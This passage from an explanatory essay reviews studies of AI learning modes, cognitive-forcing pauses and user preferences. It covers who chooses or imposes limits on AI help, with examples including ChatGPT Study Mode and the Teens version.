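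People became more confident after every style of advice, including the Socratic questions, which left their accuracy unchanged. Asking people to reflect can therefore make them more confident without improving their judgement.

### What people like and what helps them

In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, people's preferences didn't follow accuracy. They liked the distracting context best, although its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Many wanted short advice that made the task easy, and they particularly disliked advice that ended in more questions. But people didn't simply prefer the easiest answer, since they ranked direct advice, which was the quickest to use, in the middle with step-by-step explanations.

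Buçinca and colleagues report a stronger conflict, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings give this claim only limited support. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.7 with cognitive forcing and 3.9 without it, and their wish to use the system often at 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but no more difficult.

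The conflict appears mainly in correlations. People who trusted the AI more or liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that helpful designs are unpleasant, or that people who like an AI are more willing to follow it. If the second explanation is right, making a forcing design more pleasant might not make it less effective.

Students can also misjudge what a tool has done for them. In the Turkish school, students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but their scores were about the same as those of students without AI. A company that relied on students' ratings would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit that didn't appear in the exam scores.

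This creates a problem for any company that improves its assistant by asking users which answers they prefer. The company may remove the pauses and questions that protect users' judgement, because their drawbacks are obvious and their benefits appear only later. But a poor rating isn't evidence that a pause works, since people also disliked the misleading advice and the alternative readings, and had good reasons to find both confusing.

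### Do people use learning modes when they can refuse them?

By 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all had modes designed for learning. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer at once, and how Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks whether the user understands. According to the paper, nobody had yet evaluated these features systematically in live classrooms.

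A good tutor has to do more than hold back the answer. *TeachLM* (2025) reports informal tests of all three modes on subjects from quadratic equations to black holes. None of the modes spent much time finding out what the user already knew or wanted to learn. Claude asked many questions, while ChatGPT gave away answers with little prompting. The tests suggest that some students could get the answer without leaving the mode, though no students took part and the companies may have changed the modes since.

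More than 180,000 teenagers used Study Mode in one week, according to OpenAI figures from October 2026 reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). Nearly 1.2 million used Learning Visualizations, which show ideas from maths and science. So a tool that explains things had more than six times as many teenage users as one that can hold back answers, though the two may not have been equally easy to find.

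We can't calculate from these numbers what share of teenagers used Study Mode, because the 1.2 billion ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* include adults. Some of the 180,000 may not have chosen Study Mode freely, since ChatGPT can direct teenagers to it and parents can make it the default. Comparable figures for Claude and Gemini don't seem to be public.

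Studies find that students resist guidance more than usage counts can show. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI and reports that 49% ignored guidance, 20.8% reworded their request to avoid it, and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. Students using optional learning tools explored ideas outside assessments but tried to extract answers during them. Students may therefore abandon a learning mode when they are most tempted to copy.

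Students who ignore a tutor's question may have a reason other than laziness. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), some students answered an AI assistant's questions at first, then began to challenge it or change the subject. One complained that the questions were "never ending" and asked to discuss something else. That student may have known better than the assistant what they needed. A tutor that responds to every request with another question can hinder learning as well as prevent copying.

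People may also like a learning tool without wanting to use it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI-supported worked example favourably when researchers assigned it, but few chose it when they could pick their own materials. The paper suggests that they weighed the effort against what they needed for the immediate task. High ratings from a classroom trial are therefore a poor guide to what students will use at home.

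Students use ordinary chatbots to learn as well as to get work done. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) analysed the conversations of students who were given ChatGPT accounts. Of these students, 56% used ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% used it to draft responses. Only 17% admitted in a survey to using it for drafting, so studies that rely on self-reports may underestimate how often students take shortcuts. OpenAI also reports that people test what they know in as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week. These users want practice, whether or not they turn on a mode that requires it.

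*AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used AI for shortcuts unless professors guided them towards more thoughtful uses. This suggests that whether students use a learning mode may depend as much on what a course rewards as on how the software works.

### When people choose the limit and when others impose it

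Someone may want a system to withhold answers because they expect to ask for them too often. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the chess players who could request solutions knew they relied on the AI too much, but they used it more and more over the 12 weeks. Warning them would probably not have been enough. A player who wanted to improve could reasonably have asked for that option to be removed before training began.

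*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses an economic model to show that removing an option can help even someone who would never use it. In an invented example, working through a set of problems is worth 10 points to a student, copying the answers is worth 6, and resisting the temptation to copy takes away 3. The student still does the work, since 7 is more than 6, but would have had 10 if copying hadn't been possible. The benefit comes from not having to resist temptation, so someone who isn't tempted doesn't get this benefit and may lose useful help.

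ChatGPT now has limits for teenagers that they can choose themselves and limits that others can impose on them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version for people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI began applying it in August 2026. If a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, ChatGPT can redirect them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their linked parents can also use a feature called Study Hours to choose periods when Study Mode is on by default, according to NewsBricks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens With Learning-Focused AI*. A teenager can therefore use this setting to avoid temptation, or a parent can impose it because they think it is good for the teenager.

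Letting people choose whether to limit the AI's help respects what they want, but the limit may mostly attract those who need it least. People who enjoy effortful thinking are probably more likely to turn on a mode that demands it. If researchers found that Study Mode users got better marks, the difference could come from motivation, as it did among the Lichess players who analysed their lost games. A fair test would offer the mode to a randomly selected group and compare everyone in that group, including those who never turned it on, with everyone who didn't get the offer.

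An imposed limit affects people who would never choose one, but only if they can't easily get the answer elsewhere. Students in the Turkish school worked on laptops that they could use only for the assigned tool, while a teacher and a member of staff watched the room, but a teenager doing homework can open another chatbot. The limit may then protect only those who were willing to work anyway, and the others may learn which company's chatbot gives answers fastest.

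Imposing a limit is easier to justify when the person and the system share a goal. Chess players join a training programme to get better at chess, and a maths teacher sets practice problems so that students can later solve similar ones alone. But an office worker who needs a spreadsheet formula may not want to learn how to write one. Forcing the worker to answer questions before getting it would put the designer's idea of self-improvement above the worker's goal.

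A designer can explain the limit without removing its effect, whoever sets it, because the effect doesn't depend on a false belief. The exception in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment was a message that the AI was processing an image, when the researchers had prepared its suggestions in advance. They could have told people that the pause was there to give them time to think. Similarly, Sabouri and colleagues suggest offering Socratic questioning as a "reflection mode" that people can choose, although their results give no reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

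None of the studies described here compares a limit people choose for themselves with the same limit imposed by someone else. The chess experiment comes closest, but it compared free access to solutions with no access, and no player could choose in advance to give up access. Adding a third group with that choice would show how many people want the limit, whether they keep it, and whether it helps them as much as one they can't remove.

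Such an experiment should also measure the time lost. A doctor who sees 40 AI recommendations a day would lose 20 minutes if each came after a 30-second pause. That may be worthwhile for a trainee who needs to learn, or for a diagnosis where a mistake is dangerous, but not for a routine case in which the doctor already agrees with the AI. The system could pause only when they disagree, but it would first have to ask for the doctor's answer, which also takes time.
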